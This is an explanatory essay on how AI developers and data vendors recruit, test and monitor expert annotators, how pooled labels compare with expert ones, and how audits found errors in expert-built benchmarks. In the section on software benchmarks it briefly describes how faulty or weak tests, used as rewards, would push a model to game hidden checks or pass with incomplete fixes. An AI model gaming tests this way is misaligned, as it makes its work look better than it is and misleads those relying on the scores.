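A paediatrician who wanted this work in 2026 would probably apply to a data vendor rather than to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, gives the fullest public account of what happens to applicants. It is based on interviews with more than 30 workers, most of whom used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One worker, called Katya in the report, followed a LinkedIn post offering copywriting work from $45 an hour to the website of Mercor, the vendor that also employs Alice Chiao.

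Advertised pay varies widely. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a dermatologist can make up to $250 an hour through Mercor and a poet up to $150. These are maximums for particular projects. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports Mercor's claim that it pays contractors more than $4 million a day. Its chief executive had told Gold $1 million in February. Mercor also says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If both claims are right, they average roughly $930 a week each, which is about 20 hours at Katya's advertised rate.

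Other vendors advertise their pools in similar terms. Dzieza reports that Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and that Surge AI names Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals among its contributors. A developer can't tell from such claims who judged a particular batch of answers.

Vendors first try to match people to tasks by their CVs, using what applicants say about their past as a sign of what they know now. For some jobs, applicants have hardly anything relevant to list. Dzieza found an advertisement for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor" who could explain jokes in clear, logical language. There is no degree in this subject, so the vendor has to test for the skill directly or take the applicant's word.

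### The automated interview

An AI called Melvin interviewed Katya by webcam and asked specific questions about her CV. Mercor told Mint that it also requires a small percentage of applicants to share their screens and show their work.

An interview of this kind measures how well someone can talk about her field on camera and at short notice. The vendor wants to know whether she can spot a bad answer, which is a different skill that someone with only interactional expertise may lack.

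Some systems reportedly give even more weight to how candidates speak. Bianet, a Turkish news outlet, reports that AI interviewers count filler words and words per minute, and that vendors design them to judge how logically a candidate thinks from cadence, enunciation and pacing. Bianet offers no evidence that pacing predicts good annotation. A paediatrician may pause before answering a question about a drowsy child because she is considering it carefully or because she is speaking her third language. Applicants also share tips on Reddit for passing the interview, and these can raise a candidate's score without improving her medical knowledge.

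Bianet also describes people with doctorates who didn't get a contract and could see no pattern in who did. Rejected applicants aren't neutral judges of the selection process, but a vendor could answer their criticism by publishing how well its interview scores predict later accuracy on the job.

### The arithmetic of screening

Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet, which compares this rate with those of Ivy League universities. The rate depends as much on who applies as on how good the test is, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that the accepted experts are good.

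Suppose 1,000 people apply to judge medical answers and 100 of them are qualified. A test passes 80% of the qualified applicants and wrongly passes 10% of the rest. That means 80 qualified people and 90 unqualified ones pass, so fewer than half of the 170 are qualified. If the vendor gives those 170 a second test with the same error rates, and the errors on the two tests are independent, 64 qualified people and 9 unqualified ones pass both.

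| | Qualified | Unqualified | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed one test | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Passed both tests | 64 | 9 | 88% |

The second test greatly improves the pool, but the vendor has now lost 36 of the 100 qualified applicants. That may be acceptable for copywriters, but for a rare specialism it could mean losing a third of the people in the country who can do the work and want it. If the tests favour confident native speakers, qualified applicants who are less confident or not native speakers will also be more likely to be rejected.

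The gain depends on the two tests being independent. If both are interviews, an unqualified applicant who passed the first by talking well will probably do well in the second. If half of the 90 unqualified people pass the second test instead of a tenth, the final pool has 64 qualified people and 45 unqualified ones, and the qualified share falls from 88% to 59%. A vendor would do better to follow an interview with a sample of real work than with another interview.

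Mass recruitment makes the problem worse. Mercor pays for referrals, and software can interview any number of people at little extra cost. Suppose a referral bonus brings in another 4,000 applicants, none of them qualified. Two independent tests would then pass 64 qualified people and 49 unqualified ones. The acceptance rate would fall from 7.3% to 2.3%, making the vendor look three times as selective, but the share of its experts who are qualified would fall from 88% to 57%.

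### Identity and background checks

Katya received a job offer a few weeks after her interview. To accept it, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. A background check compares a name with official and commercial records. The vendor takes a clean result as a sign that the applicant is honest and is who she says she is, but the check doesn't show who is actually doing the work.

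A criminal case in Massachusetts shows how large that gap can be. A federal judge sentenced a New Jersey man to nine years in prison for leading a scheme that placed North Korean IT workers at more than 100 American companies (Fortune, 2026). His network stole the identities of more than 80 Americans and forged Social Security cards and driving licences. A stolen identity comes with a real person's history, so a records check may find nothing wrong. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another group, which the security company Nisos infiltrated. That group used AI in job interviews and relied on a "laptop farm", a set of computers in the United States that people operate from abroad so that employers see an American connection.

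Both cases concern ordinary technology jobs, but former Mercor employees allege something similar in annotation. Their accounts appear in Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) and in *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* in the magazine's Croatian edition, Forbes Hrvatska. Five of them said there had been suspicions since November 2024 that North Korean operatives with stolen identities were working for the company, in some cases on projects for American AI laboratories. One was reviewing a candidate's video interview and expected to see somebody at home, but saw what looked like an office, with several people wearing identical headsets. Another candidate's video showed the same room from a different angle.

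The suspected operatives had a reputation as some of the best programmers on the platform. One source said they worked 80 hours a week and produced exceptionally good code. Checking the quality of their work would therefore not have exposed them.

The same report describes a second fraud. According to former employees, a Mercor manager who handled the Anthropic account hired his own brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. A colleague reported him after payments to contractors were found to exceed what Mercor had billed Anthropic for some projects. Mercor told Forbes that it had recovered the money and that its clients had suffered no financial loss. The former manager and Anthropic declined to comment. An identity check would have passed the two relatives if they used their real names, and the scheme was discovered through the accounts rather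 than a test of skill. A vendor that wants to stop both frauds needs to check identity and competence separately, and to have someone other than the hiring manager do both checks.

Identity checks also put honest applicants' personal data at risk. Bianet reports that contractors sued Mercor in April 2026 after a security breach at another company exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. A paediatrician with a clinic and a good income may decide that $150 an hour isn't worth that risk, so the checks can put off the experts vendors want to recruit.

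### Tests with known answers

Huang and colleagues, whose specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports, documented their selection in unusual detail. They recruited through universities and asked for experience reviewing papers in the area and a first-author publication. Candidates then did a short calibration task on general subjects, which tested whether they used the labels "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory" in the same way as the researchers. This is a narrower kind of agreement than OpenAI's test measured, since people can share a definition of "contradictory" and still disagree about which claims deserve the label.

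The researchers also required every annotator to be a current doctoral student. In pilot work they had found that more senior researchers, such as faculty members, had broad expertise but often paid less attention to fine detail. They give no figures for this observation, which comes from one project. It is plausible, because doctoral students spend their days checking sentences against recent papers, while a professor may be better at judging whether the research question made sense. A vendor that pays extra for seniority may therefore get annotators who are less suited to this task.

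Small differences in subject mattered too. A specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning worked more slowly and made more mistakes when checking a report on retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Outsiders would call specialists in either method experts in language models. Researchers' expertise also went out of date quickly when they changed topic. If the same is true in medicine, even "paediatrician" may be too broad a category for a question about a rare metabolic disease.

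The hidden checks took little specialist knowledge to build. The researchers took sentences from AI-written reports and planted errors of the kinds that models make, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. They only had to confirm that they had introduced an error, which is much easier than establishing whether a difficult claim is true. For the correct claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, had a language model compare each with its source, and then reviewed the claims themselves. Annotators who were later shown the hidden items confirmed that the items were sound.

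A vendor could do the same with the fever question by multiplying the dose of a medicine by ten in an otherwise good answer. A paediatrician who misses the change wasn't reading carefully enough, whatever she thinks of answers A and B. Using the comparison between A and B as a hidden check would be a mistake, because it would penalise her for a defensible opinion. Vendors can reduce the risk of rewarding mere agreement by limiting hidden checks to questions of fact and letting annotators challenge the answer key.

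The number of checks also matters. Suppose a vendor plants 20 items with known answers and requires 14 correct. An annotator who is right 80% of the time will pass in about 91% of cases, but one who is right 60% of the time will pass in 25%. With 100 items and a pass mark of 70, the 80% annotator passes more than 99% of the time and the 60% annotator about 2%. A few trick questions at the start of a project will catch someone who clicks at random, but they can't reliably separate a good annotator from a mediocre one.

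Whether the vendor pays people to take the test also affects who takes it. An unpaid test of several hours would favour people with spare time over busy doctors. Huang and colleagues paid annotators about $30 an hour on average, above the local wage for a research assistant, and told them that full payment depended on passing the hidden checks.

### Monitoring, review and removal

After the paediatrician starts work, the vendor can monitor how she works as well as what she produces. Mercor contractors told Dzieza that a program called Insightful tracked everything they did on their computers. If they didn't type for a few minutes, a message appeared to check whether they had been working, and the company could deduct time that the software classified as unproductive. Companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and prevent cheating.

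Typing is a poor measure of expert judgement. A doctor comparing two answers spends most of her time reading and thinking, and may appear more idle when she does this well. Contractors can also get round the software. Chris, a television producer, switched it off while reading instructions to seem faster, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target time. The vendor's records would then understate how long the task took.

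Other contractors often review the finished work. Dzieza describes chains in which some people write rubrics and others grade them. Vendors use the second opinion as a proxy for correctness, but in the pilot work by Huang and colleagues, reviewers with a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Goldman makes the same point about a second doctor who follows the first. A vendor can therefore pay two experts but get only one independent judgement.

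Annotators can also defer to reviewers who have power over their income. Professionals on one project told Bianet's informant they feared that a single badly rated task would end their work. Lawyers, scientists and designers complained to Dzieza that managers in their twenties barely understood the fields they were supervising. An expert in that position has a strong reason to write what the reviewer expects. Agreement will go up, and the developer may mistake it for quality.

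Removal is often abrupt. On Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, workers may log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". A man with a master's degree in divinity, who had been teaching voice models to answer with appropriate feeling, never learned whether the quality of his work had slipped, so he had no chance to correct any mistakes. At Mercor, Chris saw people admit that they had gone over the target time on a difficult task and disappear from the project the next day. If they were removed for taking too long, the company was selecting for speed and may have been losing careful annotators on difficult tasks.

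Mercor told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. This fairly answers some of the complaints about insecurity, but it doesn't explain how the company distinguishes a slow expert from a bad one.

Pay cuts also change who stays in the pool. Mercor closed a project that paid $21 an hour for tagging Instagram videos, then invited the same people back to do it for $16. Katya, one of those invited, was appalled by the rate and applied for a job at a coffee shop. People with better alternatives are likely to leave first, so a pool that passed every test may lose many of its best members within months.

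### When the expert pastes in a model's answer

An annotator who is genuine, qualified and experienced can still submit work generated by AI. Data vendors strictly forbid this, because customers are paying for human expertise and because models trained on other models' output tend to get worse. Vendors' employees said they were constantly dealing with low-quality AI text. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

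Dzieza describes a retail expert whose job was to write requests for inventory dashboards that would make a model fail. The company cut her target time from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, to make it sound more human. An interview, a background check and a CV review would all still have correctly identified her as a retail expert.

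Her request at least gave a suspicious reviewer some text to examine, whereas a preference comparison records only which answer the expert chose. If a paediatrician asks a chatbot which answer about the fever is better and copies its choice, the record looks the same as if she had thought about it for ten minutes. The developer would then be paying for a doctor's opinion but training its model on another model's, and it wouldn't notice any error that the two models share.

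Simple measures can reduce workers' use of language models but don't eliminate it. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 30% of crowdworkers used a language model for a summarising task when given no instructions about it. Asking them not to use one and blocking copy and paste cut the figure by about half. Neither number is a good estimate for doctors today, because the study is from 2023 and its participants weren't specialists.

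The evidence for other countermeasures is uneven. Hidden items with known answers have the best support as a way to detect poor work, since they caught many mistakes by well-qualified specialists. Huang and colleagues had no comparison group without the payment condition, so their study can't show whether it made annotators more careful. After the alleged infiltration, Mercor set up an anti-fraud team and began using the identity-verification company Persona. *Skandal u srcu AI revolucije*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, claims that these changes greatly reduced suspicious applications but gives no figures. The public evidence for continuous monitoring of workers' screens is weaker still, and the retail expert evaded it by turning it off.

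A developer can also openly allow AI help and record it. After their specialists judged the claims alone, Huang and colleagues showed them verdicts and reasons from a series of AI systems. They warned them that both the systems and their own earlier answers contained mistakes, and asked them to decide which answer had the better evidence. Accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% to 90.9%, though some of that gain may have come from looking at the same claims several times. The method suits claims that people can check against published sources. It would be much riskier for a doctor's preference between two answers, where there is no source to check and the AI's suggestion might replace her opinion.

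## Do experts give better feedback than non-experts?

When a doctor marks one answer about fever as better than another, she may be making several kinds of judgement at once. The right dose of a medicine is a fact anyone can look up. Whether the warning signs come early enough is a question of professional quality, and doctors have standards for it, but no reference book settles every case. Whether the answer sounds kind is a matter of taste. Experts have a large advantage on difficult facts. Their advantage on quality is harder to measure because somebody has to decide whose standard to use, and it isn't obvious what better judgement would mean for taste.

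### Ten cheap answers against one expert

Some of the early evidence favours amateurs. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave five language tasks that experts had already labelled to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid jobs. Ten workers labelled each item, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

In one task, workers read passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their majority choice matched the expert label on 176 of 177 passages. On the remaining passage, nine of the ten workers rightly disagreed with the expert label, which had classified the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

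In another task, which was closer to taste, workers scored 100 headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, fear, joy and three other emotions. Averaged over the six emotions, one expert's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, compared with 0.42 for one worker's. Averaging the scores of four workers raised the correlation to 0.59, and averaging ten raised it to 0.67. Two workers matched an expert on anger, but even ten did not on fear. Individual experts were therefore better than individual workers, but pooling a few workers usually removed the difference.

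These tasks suited amateurs, because anyone who reads English well can tell which president a sentence is about. The only standard for the emotion scores was the experts' own average, so the result shows that ordinary readers can reproduce the experts' reading of a headline, but not whether either group read it correctly.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the scores from the words in a headline. On five of the seven scales (the six emotions and an overall positive or negative rating), training on one worker's label per headline gave a better program than training on a single expert's labels. They suggest that labels from several workers mix different people's biases, while one expert's biases affect the whole set. The programs were poor, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.12, so this is only weak evidence about modern training, but it gives developers a reason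 not to have one expert label everything.

### Why a majority can beat its members

The mathematics of pooling goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of annotators choose between two answers, each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

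Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ annotators are right. If five annotators are each right 75% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 26.4%, that four are right 39.6% and that all five are right 23.7%, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. If three annotators are each right 40% of the time, the chance that exactly two are right is 28.8% and that all three are right 6.4%, so the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

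| Each annotator is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 84% | 90% | 97% | over 99% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 25% | 15% |

Adding people to a panel makes its majority vote increasingly certain to be right if each person is right more than half the time, and increasingly certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. People can easily fall below half when the wrong answer is more attractive. If most lay readers prefer a calm answer about a fever to one that lists alarming symptoms, a bigger lay panel will choose the calm answer more reliably, even when that answer leaves out something vital.

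The 90% figure also depends on the annotators' errors being independent. Suppose instead that every annotator gets the same one question in five wrong, perhaps because they all learned the same outdated rule. If each is right on 93.75% of the other questions, individual accuracy is still 75%. A majority of five is almost always right on those other questions but always wrong on the shared errors, so its overall accuracy is about 80%. Adding a thousand more annotators with the same training wouldn't raise it above 80%.

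How much raters' mistakes overlap can decide whether an expert is worth paying for. An expert who is right 85% of the time is worse than five independent amateurs whose majority vote is right 90% of the time, but better than five amateurs who tend to make the same mistakes. Experts can also share mistakes, and a panel of doctors who trained together may share more than a mixed panel of doctors and nurses.

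A simple majority also wastes information, because it counts careful and careless people equally. Snow and colleagues estimated each worker's accuracy from items with expert labels and weighted the votes accordingly. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy $a$ gets a vote of

$$\log \frac{a}{1-a}$$

A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, which is more than the combined weight of five workers who are right 60% of the time and get 0.41 each. Someone who guesses gets zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so her "safe" counts as evidence for "unsafe". A fuller version of this method improved accuracy by about 4% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The method still needed experts, because it used their labels to work out which workers to trust.

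### Questions that a crowd can't answer

Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023 as a test whose questions were meant to require more than intelligence and a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four possible answers each. Other experts, who held a PhD in the relevant field or were studying for one, then tried to answer them. So did highly skilled non-experts, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

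The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that specialist knowledge matters for hard factual questions, and that time and a browser don't replace it. But the experts differed from the answer key about a third of the time. According to LabIndex, a website that tracks AI tests, their score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes recognised in retrospect. A developer who used one specialist's answers as the reference labels for questions this hard would still introduce many errors.

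Combining the non-experts' answers by vote might not have helped much. With four options, the right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong one. If 34% of people choose it and the rest split evenly, each wrong answer gets 22%, so a large group will pick the right one. But a wrong answer chosen by 40% would beat it. The best-known part of GPQA, called Diamond, contains 198 questions selected because two experts answered them correctly and most of the non-experts did not, so the right answer could not have won a majority of the non-experts' votes.

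### When people disagree about the standard

Hate speech is harder to handle this way, because people disagree about its definition as well as about particular posts. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) recruited feminist and anti-racism activists as experts, on the grounds that they knew the subject from theory and practice. They used a written set of tests to label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, and could skip a tweet if they weren't sure. Amateurs from the crowdwork site CrowdFlower, whom Waseem deliberately did not screen, labelled the same tweets.

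Greater knowledge of a subject can make people apply a label more often or less often. The activists labelled 1.4% of the tweets racist and 13.1% sexist, while the amateurs' majority vote labelled 5.8% racist and 19.0% sexist. In Chicago, by contrast, the community members found far more aggression than the students did.

The amateurs' majority vote agreed only modestly with the activists (kappa = 0.34). On tweets where the amateurs were unanimous, kappa was 0.70. Waseem suggests using amateurs for the easy cases and sending experts the ones the amateurs disagree on. This would save money, but experts would never see a mistake that all the amateurs made.

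Waseem also trained programs to detect hate speech and reports that the ones trained on expert labels did better. The best feature set scored 91.2 with the activists' labels and 83.9 with the amateurs', on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. However, Waseem appears to have tested each program against labels from its own group. If so, the scores show that the activists' labels were easier to predict, not that they were more correct. The baseline was also higher on the activists' labels, at 77.8 against 70.8, so both programs beat their baselines by about 13 points. On a dataset from earlier work, Waseem's best system only matched the earlier system at detecting hate speech in general, and did much worse at telling racism from sexism.

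Later research often measures amateurs' accuracy by their agreement with experts. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) tested 109 crowdworkers on sexist tweets and found that their politics, personality and sexist attitudes all affected how well their labels matched the experts'. Prejudice may have made some workers miss sexism, or the experts may have had a political outlook that helped workers who shared it score higher. Agreement with the experts can't distinguish these explanations.

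On questions of taste, the people who will read an answer are the natural standard, so a developer who wants to know whether a reply sounds kind to parents should ask parents. A good writer can explain why a sentence sounds cold and suggest a warmer one better than most parents can, but that skill doesn't make her opinion about how parents feel more accurate than theirs.

### What physicians contributed to HealthBench

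HealthBench is a large attempt to describe, in rubrics written by physicians, what makes a medical answer good by professional standards. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the physicians who helped OpenAI develop it came from 60 countries. The test's conversations cover seven themes, and the rubrics assess answers on five dimensions. A subset of 1,000 hard conversations is meant to separate the stronger models.

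The best models doubled their average scores within a year, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, beat the older GPT-4o at a twenty-fifth of the cost. But worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average, and models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A lay reader could easily overlook these faults. An answer that doesn't ask whether a feverish child is drinking may seem more decisive than one that does, and a parent who sees only one good answer can't know that the next might be dangerous.

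Writing such criteria takes more expertise than applying them. It takes medical knowledge to decide that an answer should mention unusual drowsiness, but once a doctor has written that down, almost anyone can check for it. Experts may therefore add more by writing the criteria than by grading every answer. Experienced nurses or parents might also have written useful criteria that the physicians missed. HealthBench can't show whether they would have, because it scores answers against the physicians' rubrics.

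### Errors in tests that experts made

Even when experts write the reference labels, someone still has to check their work. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, at more than 500 institutions. They rejected questions that leading models could answer, and reviewers with graduate degrees examined the rest. Contributors could win $5,000 for a question in the top 50 and $500 for one in the next 500.

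Two groups have since audited Humanity's Last Exam. The research organisation FutureHouse did the first audit, which The Decoder covers in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025) describes its method in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked the whole test with help from outside specialists.

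FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, each of which typically takes a researcher hours to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also audited it. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It published the corrections in June in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

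In the other two tests in the table below, models fix or extend real software, and automated tests check whether they succeed. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept the best 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited that set and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation.

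| Material checked | Auditors | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: 321 chemistry and biology questions | FutureHouse's AI agent and independent specialists (Ríos) | Published research contradicts the official answer | About 30% contradicted, 50% supported, 20% open to interpretation |
| Humanity's Last Exam: all 2,500 questions | Zhai and colleagues, with outside experts and AI models | The question is unclear or incomplete, or the answer is wrong, including its units or format | 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |
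| FrontierMath: 350 problems | Epoch AI, with AI help | No breakdown by type | 135 corrected and 12 removed, or 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified: 138 problems that a model often failed | OpenAI, with at least six engineers per problem | Tests reject correct solutions or check for things the problem doesn't mention, among other serious faults | 59.4% faulty |
| SWE-Bench Pro: 731 tasks | OpenAI, with AI agents and five engineers per flagged task | Tests are too strict or too weak, or instructions are incomplete or misleading | 200 broken according to the AI-assisted review, 249 according to the engineers |

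These percentages can't be used to rank the tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified because its o3 model couldn't solve them consistently, and problems that a capable model fails are more likely to be faulty. The faulty problems, about 82 of them, make up 16% of the full set of 500, and the unaudited problems may include more. The audit by Zhai and colleagues doesn't show that nearly three quarters of Humanity's Last Exam is wrong, because some of the 689 questions it left unresolved may be sound. Resolving those questions would take rarer expertise or agreement among the experts.

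The way Phan and colleagues selected questions probably made matters worse, as Ríos also suggests. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong official answer. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, and removing those leaves 190. A model that correctly answers a faulty question doesn't match the official answer, so nearly all 50 faulty questions stay in. Their share rises from 5% to about 21% before review. Reviewers then had to find the errors, but according to The Decoder they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

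The software tests failed in a different way. In one problem, a model had to make a tool read a type of programming annotation. The hidden tests required a new function named exactly "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. All three original reviewers had accepted the test. Using such a test as a training reward would push the model to guess hidden names instead of writing good software.

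Faulty tests can also make a model look too good. Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were weak enough to pass an incomplete fix. Leading models went from passing 23.3% of the benchmark's tasks to 80.3% in eight months. If OpenAI is right that about 30% of the tasks are broken, then at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks.

Several of the auditors had an interest in the result. OpenAI and Alibaba build models that score better when faulty questions are removed. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI had less reason to exaggerate, since it was admitting errors in its own product. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), the corrections raised all models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. Zhai and colleagues found that models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer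 the researchers had judged faulty. That supports the revisions, but the researchers had also used models' answers to help find and fix the faults, so some of the gain may come from the method.

### When the model is better than the annotator

Expert validators scored 81.3% on GPQA Diamond, according to LabIndex, while the best models scored 93% to 94% in June 2026. The experts' score is, if anything, too high, because Diamond favours questions that experts had answered correctly. LabIndex also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, so a difference of a point or two between the top models means little.

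A model can outperform the people who trained it partly because their random mistakes largely cancel out over many labels, as they do in a majority vote, though shared mistakes don't. Models also gain knowledge that no annotator supplied, both from the text they were first trained on and from tasks that software can check.

When a model is more accurate than an expert, the expert's labels are less useful for correcting the model, but they can still help people find its errors. Suppose a model judges 1,000 answers safe or unsafe and is right on 950. A doctor judges the same answers, is right on 800, and makes her errors independently of the model's. They will disagree on 230 answers. The model will be right on 190 of these and the doctor on 40, so a developer who always follows the doctor will make the labels much less accurate. But the 230 disagreements include 40 of the model's 50 errors,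 so someone who checks those answers carefully, perhaps against test results or published guidelines, can find most of the model's mistakes.

She and the model both make the remaining ten errors, so these go unnoticed. The number of shared errors grows if her mistakes and the model's are correlated, for example because the model was trained on textbooks that she also studied.

Models can also help find experts' mistakes. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or its official answer. This resembles the case of the nine workers who rejected the label on the Egyptian president. Somebody still has to decide who is right, and experts don't always defer to the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers judged more tasks broken than the AI-assisted review did. The biggest difference was over weak tests, which the engineers named as the most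 common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for models, instead of adapting tasks from old software projects. It points to GDPval, where specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the whole solution. This costs more than automated tests, but reviewers can accept a good solution that nobody anticipated.

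Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes a project in which the mathematician Lauren Williams and other reviewers graded AI systems' answers to mathematical problems. A few answers were correct and novel, with proofs very different from the human authors'. Others were correct but strange or clunky, and some needed revision because of mathematical errors or inadequate citations. Reviewers have to know the existing proofs to recognize a novel one, and they have to know whose work an answer relied on to notice a missing citation.

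## What should happen when experts disagree?

Psychiatrists who disagree about what a chatbot should say to a suicidal user can't settle it the way mathematicians can settle a dispute about a proof, by going through it line by line until one of them finds the gap. Two studies published in 2026 measured how much mental health professionals agree on such questions. In one they hardly agreed at all, and in the other they agreed most of the time.

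### Three psychiatrists and six clinicians

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, invented messages from users with conditions ranging from attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to psychosis. The messages varied in how serious the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four language models gave 90 answers each. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and practising on examples. They then separately rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm.

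The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor, which is poor by the convention Jafari and colleagues follow (anything below 0.40). The psychiatrists' ratings lay on average 0.602 points from their mean for answers about hallucinations, 0.598 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 for answers about ADHD. These distances are moderate, since ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Seven of the ten most disputed answers did concern those topics, but the average distance was slightly larger for hallucinations.

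Agreement was lowest on how clearly an answer explained the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this factor. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Expert A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Expert C stressed cultural context. Because a chatbot can't determine how isolated a user is or whom they might turn to, C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for the answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues concluded that more practice at applying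 the scales in the same way (calibration) wouldn't remove such disagreements.

Bentley (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, a safety evaluation developed by the mental health company Spring Health. Language models playing users with various levels of suicide risk held 90 conversations with chatbots. After training, six licensed clinicians, all Spring Health employees, rated the conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their answers on a 30-item form determined each conversation's rating on five dimensions. The top rating was "best practice" and the worst was "high potential for harm", with "suboptimal but low potential for harm" in between. A separate category covered dimensions that didn't apply to the conversation. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77.

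That figure isn't comparable with the psychiatrists' ICCs because it is a different measure. Jafari and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.147 for all their ratings together, so the gap between the studies is real and very large.

### Why one group agreed and the other didn't

VERA-MH's clinicians judged whole conversations, whereas the psychiatrists saw one message and one answer. This could matter a great deal, because raters can learn more about the person receiving an answer from a longer conversation. Expert B said that raters have to imagine that person, and that two raters may imagine different people.

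But showing experts whole conversations isn't enough to make them agree. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated 18 complete counselling sessions in Japanese, in which one AI played the counsellor and another the client. The researchers deliberately held no calibration exercise. The ICC for a single rater was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales. It was 0.03 on the fifth, which covered how well the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing, probably in part because the simulated clients rarely made any.

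Training may explain more of the gap. VERA-MH's clinicians had training before they started and general feedback after every 30 conversations. The feedback can't have created the agreement, because alpha was already 0.81 on the first 30 conversations, before any feedback. It may have kept agreement from falling later.

The shared employer is harder to rule out. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, whereas VERA-MH's clinicians worked under the same institutional procedures. Bentley concedes that this may have inflated the VERA-MH clinicians' agreement. All the study's authors work for the company and hold equity in it, so they had an interest in a good result. They have, however, published the conversations and ratings for others to check.

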